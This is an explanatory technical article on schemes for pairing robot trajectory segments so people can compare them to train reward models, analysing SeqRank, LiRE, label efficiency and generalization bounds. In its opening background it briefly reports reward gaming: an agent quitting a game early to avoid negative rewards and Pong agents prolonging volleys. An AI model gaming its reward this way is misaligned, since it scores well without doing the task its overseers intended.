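# Trajectory comparison schemes for learning reward models from human preferences

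## Reward learning from comparisons, and three ways to arrange them

A trajectory comparison scheme is a rule for pairing recordings of a robot's behavior so that a person can judge which is better. The judgments train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behavior in place of a reward function that nobody has managed to write down. Researchers call this field preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

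Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. This requires a reward function, and for many tasks it is unclear what that function should be. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not obvious which one. Measuring success can also require extra hardware. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, list accelerometers to detect that a door has opened, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects. Even when success can be measured, the agent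 may find a way to score highly without doing the task. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent that leaves a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Demonstrations avoid some of this, but they require a person to perform the task with the robot's body, which is hard when the body has many joints and a nonhuman shape. Judging takes less skill, so a person who can't steer a simulated one-legged hopper through a backflip can still recognize the better of two attempts. People could also score attempts instead of comparing them, but Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, especially in continuous control tasks such as locomotion.

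### The training loop

Most of the methods in this field share one loop. In the form that PEBBLE gives it, the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent acts under its current policy and stores each step in a *replay buffer*, a running archive of its experience.
2. At fixed intervals comes a feedback session. The program draws pairs of *trajectory segments* from the buffer, each a short recorded stretch of states and actions, and shows them to a person one pair at a time.
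3. The person gives an *answer*: the first segment is better, the second is better or, in many versions, the two are equal. The program stores the two segments and the answer together.
4. An optimizer refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. The program recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer with the new model, the policy trains on those rewards, and the loop returns to the first step.

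The fifth step matters because PEBBLE trains its policy with an *off-policy* algorithm, which learns from old experience as well as new. Earlier versions of the reward model scored the old experience, so without relabeling, the policy would train on a mixture of outdated rewards.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers at the start instead of throughout training, and performance suffered. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early segments never covered, and the reward model has to extrapolate. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

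At the start of training, an untrained robot twitches, and a person comparing two clips of this has little basis for preferring one. PEBBLE therefore begins with unsupervised exploration, in which the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips people compare then show behavior varied enough to judge.

### From an answer to a reward

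An answer is a choice between two segments, while the policy needs a number for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Write $\hat r_\theta(\sigma)$ for the sum of the rewards that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the steps of segment $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_j$ is

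$$P_\theta[\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j] = \frac{\exp \hat r_\theta(\sigma_i)}{\exp \hat r_\theta(\sigma_i) + \exp \hat r_\theta(\sigma_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\hat r_\theta(\sigma_i) - \hat r_\theta(\sigma_j))\big)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the stored answers. With $y = 1$ when the person preferred $\sigma_i$ and $y = 0$ when the person preferred $\sigma_j$, one answer contributes

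$$-\big[\,y \log P_\theta[\sigma_i \succ \sigma_j] + (1-y)\log P_\theta[\sigma_j \succ \sigma_i]\,\big].$$

In an example with two segments of three steps each, the current model assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 to the steps of the first, which sum to 2.0, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the steps of the second, which sum to 1.0. The predicted probability $P$ that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.731. If the person prefers the first, the loss is $-\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If the person prefers the second, the loss is $-\log 0.269 \approx 1.313$. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums is $P - y$, where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first segment and 0 if they prefer the second. Gradient descent therefore widens the gap after the expected answer, where the slope has magnitude 0.269, and narrows it after the surprising answer, where the magnitude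 is 0.731.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any prediction when the segments are equally long. This is one reason why Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards before they train a policy on them. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.731 above to about 0.708 and caps predictions at 0.95.

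### Three schemes on four segments

The loss does not determine which pairs a person should see. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method for choosing them. SeqRank reuses segments from earlier questions, so that answers can be combined to infer preferences about pairs that no person has compared. In each question, the already compared segment is called the *defender* and the new one the *challenger*. The paper proposes two rules for choosing the defender.

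Suppose the program samples four segments, A, B, C and D, in that order, with true rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 8. The person never sees these rewards but prefers the segment with the higher reward in each comparison.

**Independent pairwise comparison** is the conventional scheme. Each question uses two new segments. For example, the person compares A with B and prefers A, then compares C with D and prefers D. None of the four segments is used again, so no comparison links the first pair to the second.

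**Sequential comparison** makes the most recently sampled segment the defender. For example, a person might compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, and prefer A, B and D respectively. Since A beat B and B beat C, transitivity implies that A is preferred to C, so the person doesn't need to compare them. Hwang and colleagues add such *inferred labels* to the training data alongside the *direct labels* that the person gave. How D ranks against A and B can't be inferred, because inference only works across consecutive comparisons whose preferences go in the same direction, and the direction changes at C.

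**Root comparison** compares each new segment with the most preferred segment so far. If a person prefers A to B, then A to C, and then D to A, we can infer by transitivity that they also prefer D to B and C.

| Scheme | Questions | Direct labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | A–B, C–D | A≻B, D≻C | none |
| Sequential | A–B, B–C, C–D | A≻B, B≻C, D≻C | A≻C |
| Root | A–B, A–C, A–D | A≻B, A≻C, D≻A | D≻B, D≻C |

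Root comparison ranks five of the six possible pairs here. It leaves B and C unranked, although they were compared directly in the chain. In general, root comparison builds a tree. A challenger that loses to the current root becomes its child, and one that wins becomes the new root, with the old tree beneath it. Each segment counts as better than every segment below it, but two losers on separate branches remain unranked.

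The number of labels depends heavily on the order of sampling. If D had come first, it would have won every round, and root comparison would have produced three direct labels and no inferred ones. Over random orders and long series, Hwang and colleagues put the average at 2 labels per answer for root comparison and 1.392 for sequential comparison, compared with 1 for independent pairs.

The schemes also differ in how many segments they show a person. For N answers, independent pairs take 2N segments, while the other two schemes take N + 1 (two for the first question and one for each question after it). For 100 answers, that is 200 segments compared with 101. The other two schemes are easier on the person because, after the first question, one of the two segments is already familiar. Hwang and colleagues describe the benefit differently in the slides for their paper, writing that under independent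 pairs the person "must remember 2𝑁 different trajectories". That overstates the burden, since no question involves more than two segments and a person can forget each pair after answering. The drawback of showing fewer segments is that the reward model learns from about half as many distinct ones.

There is a wrinkle in the definition of root comparison. In words, Hwang and colleagues define the defender as the most preferred of the previously sampled segments, and their slides and their description of the tree agree with that. Their formula is different. It selects

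$$\arg\max_{\sigma \in K_n} \theta^\top \phi(\sigma),$$

where $K_n$ is the set of the first $n$ segments, $\phi$ is a neural network that encodes a segment as a list of features, and $\theta$ holds the weights of the *learned* reward. The paper writes the true weights as $\theta^*$. Read literally, then, the formula chooses the segment that the current reward model scores highest, which early in training need not be the one that people preferred. In the example, a poor model might score B above A, and the second question would be B–C although A had just beaten B. The labels would still be valid, but the tree with the reigning winner at its root would be gone, and the average of 2 labels per answer rests on that tree. With $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta$ and a person who never errs, the formula and the words agree. A missing asterisk seems the likeliest explanation, and root comparison below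 means the version in words.

### Asking in parallel or one at a time

Under independent pairs the program can draw all 2N segments at the start of a session and send the N questions to N different people. A chain allows this too, although its name suggests otherwise. Once the program has sampled segments 1 to N + 1, the questions are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and so on, whatever the answers turn out to be. The inference happens afterward. (If several people share a chain, of course, an inferred label may join one person's preference to another's.)

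Root comparisons within a series cannot be answered in parallel, because each answer determines which segment carries over to the next question. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per question. At 4 seconds each, 1,000 answers take one person about 67 minutes. Ten people working at once could finish independent pairs or a chain in under 7 minutes, while a single root series would still take 67. Ten root series could run in parallel, but then no label would compare segments from different series. This limitation matters when buying labels from a crowd, but not when one person does all the labeling.

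Taken literally, the formula would remove the delay, because Hwang and colleagues refit the reward model only after all N answers of a session. Since $\theta$ stays fixed during the session, the program could work out every defender before the first question.

In any of the schemes, the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Kaufmann and colleagues make it a criterion for their survey that the agent can keep learning while the human is away, and a robot can keep acting between answers in a root series. The two new schemes, chains and root series, allow less freedom in choosing questions, because one side of each question is already settled and only the challenger is left to choose. With independent pairs, a program can search many candidate pairs for the most informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, drew ten times as many candidate pairs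 as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most, though in some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

The schemes also cannot be applied retroactively to unrelated pairs that people have already judged. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength from signals such as response times, likewise notes that SeqRank and LiRE, a later list-building method, need control over which questions the annotator is asked.

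### What SeqRank assumes

Hwang and colleagues make three assumptions in their analysis. *Uniformness* means that the program samples every segment uniformly from the replay buffer. The segments therefore arrive in random order of quality, and the averages of 1.392 and 2 depend on that random order. *Completeness* means that for any two segments a person strictly prefers one or the other, so there are no ties and no skipped questions. *Transitivity* means that whoever prefers $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to $\sigma_k$ also prefers $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_k$, which is required to infer any labels.

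Completeness is stricter than common practice. Christiano and colleagues let labelers mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced LiRE in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They call labels of better, worse or equal the current norm, restate SeqRank's assumptions to include ties, and acknowledge that transitivity may fail in practice.

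In the simulations no person answers at all. A *simulated teacher*, a program with access to the task's true reward $r$, takes the person's place:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t r(s^i_t, a^i_t) > \sum_t r(s^j_t, a^j_t), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This teacher never makes a mistake. (It resolves exact ties in favor of the second segment, which hardly matters when rewards vary continuously.) Its preferences are also transitive, because it ranks segments by a single number. Every label SeqRank infers is therefore as correct as a direct one, which is the most favorable setting the method could have. Hwang and colleagues were following common practice in using this teacher, but Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) had already criticized that practice in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning. They called it unrealistic to evaluate methods on the ideal teacher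 alone, and built other simulated teachers that make mistakes, choose inconsistently or give more weight to the end of a segment.

The error-free teacher also doesn't match the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for some inconsistency in the answers. For the pair worked out above, the model predicts that the better segment wins 73% of the time. If the predicted rewards were the true ones, the teacher would choose that segment every time. A reward model that fits such answers can always lower its loss by scaling up the rewards. Multiplying them all by ten, for example, raises the 0.731 to 0.99995. Choi and colleagues note that a common design passes the reward model's output through a bounded function, which limits this scaling.

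### Where the schemes came from

Comparing each new behavior with the best one so far predates SeqRank. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarm robots in mind. An expert can neither write a reward for such robots nor demonstrate the right behavior, but can tell a better performance from a worse one. The robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against the earlier ones, and the robot used the ranking to search for a better policy.

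A year later the same three researchers wrote that the expert in that method compares each new demonstration with the previous best. In the 2011 paper itself, the expert has the more demanding task of placing each new policy among *all* the archived ones, so after $t$ demonstrations the archive holds $t(t-1)/2$ ordered pairs, or 105 for 15 demonstrations. The method is closer to a full ranked list than to root comparison.

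*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses best-so-far comparison. For each demonstration, the expert gives one bit of feedback, indicating whether it improves on the best so far. The algorithm then searches for the policy most worth showing next, allowing for both possible answers. Both the defender and the challenger therefore depend on the expert's last answer, whereas in SeqRank the challenger is drawn at random. APRIL is designed to find one good policy in as few demonstrations as possible, and it models the expert's preferences only for that purpose. It was tested on two small simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and scheduling cancer drug doses, with a program playing the expert. After about 15 demonstrations, it matched a method that had been given an expert's own trajectory to learn from.

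APRIL did not add inferred labels, and they would have made little difference. It looked for a scoring function that puts the winner of each comparison at least one point above the loser, with a penalty for any shortfall. If C is a point above B and B is a point above A, then C is already two points above A, so also requiring C to beat A changes nothing. With the cross-entropy loss, every extra pair adds its own term, but the term for an inferred pair is weak. When neighboring segments are one point apart, each direct label pushes with a force of 0.269, as in the worked example. The inferred pair is two points apart, so the model already gives it a probability of 0.881, and its label pushes with a force of only 0.119. An inferred label therefore reinforces the direct labels, but by less than another direct label of the same kind would.

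Independent pairs became standard with Christiano and colleagues. Experts in earlier work had judged whole demonstrations, but Christiano and colleagues cut the recordings into clips of 1 to 2 seconds. This let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. With 700 human answers per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Short clips were easy to obtain, and with a whole buffer of them, there was little reason to show the same one twice.

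Later work kept the pairs but improved the learner. PEBBLE added the exploration phase and the relabeled buffer. Meta-Reward-Net, which Runze Liu and colleagues published in 2022, trains the reward model and the policy as two nested optimization problems. Hwang and colleagues built SeqRank on both learners, with the Meta-Reward-Net version as the main one. They kept PEBBLE's exploration phase at 9,000 steps throughout. Their baselines are the two original learners, which use independent pairs. Switching from a baseline to a chain or a root series both increases the number of labels the reward model trains on and reduces the number of distinct segments those labels cover.

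## Counting the labels that each answer yields

Chains and root series yield extra labels, which Hwang and colleagues measure by *feedback efficiency*, the number of labeled pairs, direct and inferred, divided by the number of answers. Independent pairs always score 1. The averages below for chains and root series cover all orders of sampling and assume no ties or mistaken answers unless stated otherwise.

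### Ten segments, nine answers

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the two schemes with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of sampling, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Ten segments form 45 pairs, and both schemes ask nine questions about them. If each segment goes by its reward, the nine answers in the chain are

$$2 < 5 > 1 < 8 > 6 > 4 > 3 < 7 < 9 < 10.$$

Transitivity lets us infer labels only within a stretch where all the signs point the same way. The stretches 2–5, 5–1 and 1–8 give one label each. The falling stretch 8, 6, 4, 3 gives labels for all six of its pairs, three of them inferred, and so does the rising stretch 3, 7, 9, 10. The total is 15 labels, nine direct and six inferred.

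Root comparison builds a tree from the same segments. Segment 5 beats 2 and then 1, so both become its children. Segment 8 then beats 5 and becomes the root, with 5 as its child. Segments 6, 4, 3 and 7 each lose to 8 and also become its children. Segment 9 beats 8, and 10 beats 9. In the final tree, 10 is above nine segments, 9 above eight, 8 above seven, and 5 above two. The total is 26 labels, of which 17 are inferred.

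### The root average

When the *n*-th segment loses to the current root, it adds one label. When it wins, it adds *n* − 1, because the old root already stood above all the other segments and the new one now stands above the old root. In a random order, the *n*-th segment is the best so far with probability 1/*n*. On average it therefore adds

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 1 = 2 - \frac{2}{n}$$

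labels. Summing over *M* segments gives $2(M - H_M)$, where $H_M = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$. Since $H_M$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *M*, dividing by the *M* − 1 answers gives an efficiency that tends to 2. Hwang and colleagues prove the same formula, and the 100% gain they report is this limit.

Short sessions fall well below the limit. A session with ten segments yields an average of 14.1 labels from nine answers, or 1.57 per answer. The published example yields 26, which only about one random order in 43 would match or exceed. Its two best segments happened to arrive last, so each outranked every segment before it. If the order had been reversed, segment 10 would have won every round and the root scheme would have produced only the nine direct labels, while the chain would still have produced 15.

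That sensitivity persists in longer sessions. If the last of 101 segments wins, that one answer adds 100 labels. Over a 100-answer session, the root scheme's efficiency has a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of 0.68, and the standard deviation approaches 0.71 as sessions get longer. The yield is reliably close to its mean only when averaged over many sessions.

### The chain average and a correction

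In a chain, consider two segments that lie *d* steps apart. The scheme labels this pair only if the whole stretch of *d* + 1 segments from one to the other rises or falls without a turn. Of the (*d* + 1)! possible orders of the stretch, two qualify, so the chance is 2/(*d* + 1)!. Asthana and Godbole (2026), in *An Alternative Proof of an Erdős-Rényi Law*, start from the same probability in their study of unbroken rising or falling blocks in random permutations. A chain of *M* segments has *M* − *d* pairs at distance *d*, so the average number of labels is

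$$\sum_{d=1}^{M-1} \frac{2(M-d)}{(d+1)!} \approx 2(e-2)M - 2.$$

The approximation is already within 0.004 for four segments. Divided by *M* − 1 answers, it tends to 2(*e* − 2), or about 1.437.

Hwang and colleagues arrive at a different limit, 1/(*e* − 2), or about 1.392. They use a recurrence for the average number of labels $a_M$:

$$a_M = 2 - \frac{2}{M!} + \sum_{j=2}^{M-1} \frac{2j}{(j+1)!}\, a_{M-j+1}.$$

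Here *j* is the length of the first unbroken stretch, and 2*j*/(*j* + 1)! is the probability that it has this length. The terms outside the sum count the labels within this stretch. The factor $a_{M-j+1}$ comes from treating the remaining segments, starting from the one where the direction turned, as a new chain in random order.

They aren't in random order, and four segments are enough to show it. The 24 possible orders fall into three groups:

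| Direction of the three comparisons | Orders | Labels in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turn | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| One turn | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Two turns | 10 | 3 | 30 |

The total is 90 labels, so the exact mean is 3.75, which matches the sum over *d*. The recurrence gives 3.722, which cannot be the exact mean because multiplying it by 24 gives 89.33 labels, and the total must be a whole number.

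The discrepancy arises because the recurrence ignores the comparison before the turn. Suppose the second segment beats both the first and the third. The recurrence puts the chance that the fourth is lower than the third at 1/3, which would be correct if we knew only that the second beat the third. Knowing that the second also beat the first makes it more likely to be a high-scoring segment, which leaves more room for the third to be fairly good and the fourth to fall below it. The true chance is 3/8. Half of all first turns are peaks like this one, and the other half are valleys, where the same error occurs with the order reversed.

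The published gain of 39.2% is therefore slightly too low, and the limit should be 43.7%. The error understates the paper's own method, but root comparison still comes out ahead of the chain. Choi and colleagues repeat the 1.392 figure in their comparison of schemes. The paper's claim of "at least" 39.2% holds for the chain in sessions of 13 or more answers, but shorter sessions average less.

### Best orders, worst orders and session length

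The table gives the number of labels, with labels per answer in parentheses.

| Scheme | 9 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 9 (1) | 100 (1) |
| Chain, exact average | 12.4 (1.37) | 143.1 (1.43) |
| Chain, by the published recurrence | 12.1 (1.34) | 138.8 (1.39) |
| Root, average | 14.1 (1.57) | 191.6 (1.92) |
| Chain or root, best order | 45 (5) | 5,050 (50.5) |
| Chain or root, worst order | 9 (1) | 100 (1) |

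Both schemes label every pair when the segments arrive from worst to best. When they arrive from best to worst, the chain again labels every pair, but the root scheme infers nothing. The same happens to the root scheme whenever the best segment is among the first two, which has probability 2/*M* for *M* segments, or one in five for ten segments. The chain's worst case is an order in which segments are alternately better and worse than the one before.

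The best cases are of little practical use because long unbroken stretches are rare. Asthana and Godbole's formula gives an average of 1.6 unbroken stretches of five segments, and 0.27 of six, in a random series of 101 segments. They also prove that the longest stretch grows only like ln *n*/ln ln *n*, so lengthening a chain mostly adds more short stretches, and its efficiency levels off.

Hwang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on average efficiency that holds with high probability once there are enough sessions. The bound is 0.696 for the chain and 1 for root comparison. Neither figure guarantees anything new, because every answer yields its own direct label and efficiency is therefore at least 1 in any session.

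### A knockout tournament yields more

A knockout tournament, in which winners meet winners, yields more labels on average than root comparison from the same *M* − 1 answers on *M* segments. With eight segments, the first round has four matches, and each yields one label. In each of the two semifinals, the winner outranks both the loser and the segment that the loser had beaten, so each semifinal yields two labels. In the final, the winner outranks the loser and the three segments beneath it, which adds four more. The total is 12 labels from seven answers, whatever the order of the segments, compared with an average of 10.6 for root comparison.

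A knockout with $M = 2^k$ segments has $k$ rounds, each adding $M/2$ labels, for a total of $(M \log_2 M)/2$. For 128 segments, 127 answers yield 448 labels, or 3.5 per answer, compared with an average of 245 labels for root comparison. The number of labels per answer in a knockout grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of segments.

Late in a root series, the reigning segment has a large tree beneath it and the challenger has none. The reigning segment usually wins, which adds only one label. A knockout has the advantage because it matches trees of equal size, so either result adds the same number of labels.

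Knockouts also suit a crowd of labelers better. Both schemes use 128 distinct segments, but a knockout needs only seven rounds, and people can answer all the questions in a round at the same time. In a root series, they must answer the 127 questions one after another. However, labelers are less familiar with the segments in a knockout, because half of its questions, those in the first round, show a person two new segments.

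### Building a full ranked list

None of these schemes guarantees a label for every pair. LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, does so by asking several questions about each new segment. It keeps a ranked list and finds the new segment's place by *binary insertion*:

1. The person compares the new segment with one from the middle of the list.
2. If the new segment is worse, the search continues in the lower half. If it is better, the search continues in the upper half.
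3. If the two are equal, the new segment joins the other's group and the search ends.
4. Otherwise the halving continues until only one position is left.

Without ties, inserting the *n*-th segment takes at most $\log_2 n$ answers, rounded up, so building a list of *M* segments takes on the order of *M* log *M* answers. These answers label all *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs. For the ten segments above, Choi and colleagues' algorithm uses 24 answers to label all 45 pairs, or 1.88 labels per answer. The average over all orders is 22.2 answers, or 2.03 labels per answer. No method that relies on two-way comparisons could average fewer than $\log_2 10! \approx 21.8$ answers.

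At this size, the list is only modestly more efficient than an average root series. The gap widens as the list grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of *M* while the number of answers grows much more slowly. Without ties, 100 answers are enough to sort about 28 segments, which produces 378 labels, or 3.8 per answer. If 500 answers all go into a single list, it reaches about 95 segments and 4,465 labels, or 8.9 per answer.

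Getting more labels from each answer means that the person judges fewer kinds of behavior. Choi and colleagues measure this by *sample diversity*, the number of distinct segments divided by the number of answers. It is 2 for independent pairs and just above 1 for chains, root series and knockouts. For a ranked list it falls as the list grows, to 0.28 after 100 answers and 0.19 after 500. To limit the fall, LiRE by default starts a new list after every 100 answers. With 500 answers, five such lists would cover about 140 segments, compared with 95 in a single list, but would yield 1,890 labels instead of 4,465 because segments in different lists are not ranked against each other.

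Ties change these figures a great deal. In simulations on stored robot data, Choi and colleagues measured 11.33 labels per answer and a sample diversity of 0.474 with lists of 100 answers, or about 47 segments per list instead of 28. Their simulated teacher calls two segments equal when their total rewards differ by less than 12.5 on a scale from 0 to 250. A tie places a segment immediately and adds no new rank, so there were on average only 9.3 distinct ranks to search. Much of the measured efficiency therefore comes from the teacher's coarse distinctions, and a teacher who made finer ones would need to give more answers per segment. Ties probably also explain why SeqRank yielded 2.20 labels per answer in these tests, well above the 1.392 that Choi and colleagues quote for it, since a tie need not break a run of consistent preferences.

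### What the inferred labels add

Efficiency counts every label equally, but an inferred label adds no information beyond the answers. As with APRIL, any reward model that fits the direct labels also fits the inferred ones, including all 17 in the ten-segment tree. Nine yes-or-no answers carry at most nine bits of information, however many pairs a program derives from them.

Inferred labels can still affect training, because they change how much weight each pair has in the loss and can increase the number of training steps.

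*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, where each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the model can represent a reward function that exactly reproduces the preference probabilities of all those pairs, the weights don't affect the best fit given unlimited data. Otherwise, the model can't fit every pair exactly, and the weights determine which ones it fits more accurately.

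In the ten-segment tree, adding the inferred labels cuts the direct labels' share of the loss from 100% to 35%. Segment 10 was compared only once but appears in nine labels, all of them wins. This shifts the emphasis toward telling the best behavior from the rest, which might help a policy find good behavior, but also toward easy pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that a model with moderate errors still orders two items correctly if their true scores are far enough apart, and an inferred pair is always further apart than the direct pairs that imply it.

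Statisticians have studied a similar question under the name *rank breaking*, which means splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting a model to them. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) analyzes many users who each rank *k* randomly assigned items, with some randomness in the rankings. A program can use all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs from each ranking or only *k*/2 pairs that share no items. Both choices come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest error that any method could guarantee. For rankings of ten items, using 45 pairs instead of five therefore does not improve the rate of learning, although it may reduce the error by a constant factor, which can matter when each answer takes a person's time.

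Those users each supplied a complete order of their items. Chains and root trees leave some pairs unranked, so their labels need more careful weighting. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that simple rank breaking performs about as well as fitting whole rankings when the rankings are complete. When they are partial, it can be inconsistent, meaning that the estimate can settle on the wrong values even with infinite data. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) attributes this to treating correlated pairs as independent. In the simulations of *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), carefully chosen weights remove the problem, while equal weights on randomly chosen pairs generally do not. With little data, however, the equally weighted estimate can have the smaller error, because it varies less from sample to sample.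 SeqRank weights every label equally, but the risk of inconsistency applies mainly to labels from people, whose answers are noisy, unlike the simulated teacher's.

In their analysis, Hwang and colleagues set the number of reward-model updates equal to the number of labels divided by the batch size. Doubling the labels therefore doubles the updates, which is why they derive faster convergence for the training loss. A program that uses independent pairs could make as many updates by going through its labels twice.

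Choi and colleagues trained reward models on 500 simulated answers for each of eight manipulation tasks, then increased the training from 300 epochs to 5,000. With the usual exponential form of the Bradley-Terry model, average success rose from 40% to 57% for independent pairs and from 46% to 75% for ranked lists. Independent pairs with long training therefore did better than ranked lists with short training. If an epoch is one pass through all the labels, the independent pairs in that comparison had about 2.5 million label presentations and the ranked lists about 1.7 million, so some of the benefit of extra labels at 300 epochs may come from extra training. The results don't show that extra training explains all of the benefit, because ranked lists were still 18 percentage points ahead when both were trained for 5,000 epochs.

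Choi and colleagues attribute that advantage to the information a ranked list conveys about the relative strength of preferences, which they call second-order preference. If a person prefers C to B and B to A, a model trained on all three pairs can learn that the preference for C over A is stronger than the preference for C over B. They add that a model trained on independent pairs cannot learn this, because each segment is compared with at most one other. They also argue that SeqRank's lists are too short to convey much about strength.

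But the direct labels alone already imply that ordering of strengths. If a scalar reward puts C above B and B above A, the gap between C and A is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either. The third label also doesn't show whether the gap between C and B is larger than the gap between B and A. Segments with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same labels as segments with rewards of 1, 2 and 100. In a long list, the number of other segments that fall inside a gap is a rough clue to its size, but that clue also comes from the answers that placed the segments in one list.

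The better part of the argument concerns which questions the person answers. If every segment had its own freely adjustable score, independent pairs would leave the scores of different pairs with no common scale. Hajek and colleagues show that the lower bound on error for unbiased estimates becomes infinite when the items split into groups that nobody compares with each other. A chain, a tree or a ranked list avoids this by connecting its segments. However, a reward model computes rewards from states and actions with shared parameters instead of giving each segment a separate score, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Pukdee and colleagues generalize connectivity to such models. For a linear model, it depends on how widely the differences between compared items cover the directions in feature space. Independent pairs, which contain twice as many distinct segments as a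 chain, may cover those directions well enough to put the segments on a common scale.

The evidence from ranked lists therefore supports asking linked questions more clearly than it supports adding inferred labels. One could measure the effect of the inferred labels separately by training two reward models on the same root series for the same number of steps, with the inferred labels included for only one.

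## Data dependency and generalization bounds

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Labels from a chain or a root series are not independent. Suppose the program samples three segments, A, B and C, at random and there are no ties. The chance that a person prefers A to C is 1/2. Once the person has preferred A to B, A is more likely to be a good segment, and the chance rises to 2/3. If the person then prefers B to C, it rises to 1.

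Errors average out more slowly when labels depend on each other. An unrepresentative segment does little harm if it appears in one label out of 100, but in a root series the same segment may appear in all 100. A reward model can then fit its training labels well and still score new behavior badly. A *generalization bound* is a proven upper limit on the difference between the loss on new pairs and the loss on the training labels. Hwang and colleagues derive one for each of the three schemes and conclude that root comparison generalizes as well as independent pairs, while chain comparison generalizes slightly worse. However, their formulas rank the schemes differently when realistic numbers are used.

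### Drawing the dependencies

The main tool is the *dependency graph*, described in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022), a survey that SeqRank builds on. Each vertex is one training example, and any two groups of examples with no edge between them must be statistically independent. For preference labels, the natural graph joins two labels whenever they share a segment. A label's *degree* is the number of other labels it is joined to, and the *maximum degree*, Δ, is the largest in the graph.

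The four segments A, B, C and D from the first section, with rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 8, give these graphs:

| Scheme | Labels | Edges | Maximum degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | A≻B, D≻C | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential | A≻B, B≻C, D≻C, A≻C | 5 | 3 |
| Root | A≻B, A≻C, D≻A, D≻B, D≻C | 8 | 4 |

In the root series, the label D≻A shares a segment with all four other labels. Without its inferred label A≻C, the chain would be a simple path, and no label would share a segment with more than two others. With *M* segments, a label's degree is at most 2(*M* − 2), because each of its two segments can be paired with only *M* − 2 segments outside the label.

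The proof sorts the labels into groups in which no segment appears twice. The labels within a group are independent, so the standard theory for independent data applies to each group. If Δ is the maximum degree, Δ + 1 groups are always enough, because each label shares a segment with at most Δ others and can therefore be placed in a group that contains none of them. The resulting bound treats *S* dependent labels as about *S*/(Δ + 1) independent ones.

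Zhang and Amini analyze a ranking problem in which every positive example is paired with every negative one. For example, two positives and three negatives make six pairs, which fit into three rounds of two pairs each. Their generalization bound depends on the size of the smaller class (two in this example) rather than on the total number of pairs.

*McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) obtains the same kind of result by a different method, approximating the graph by a forest, meaning a graph without cycles. It defines a *forest complexity* that measures how much the dependence weakens the guarantee. This complexity equals *n* for *n* independent examples, is at most 4*n* − 3 for a tree, and grows no faster than $n^{1.5}$ for a square grid. The direct labels of a chain, taken alone, form a path, which is a tree,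 so their dependence weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor.

### Training loss

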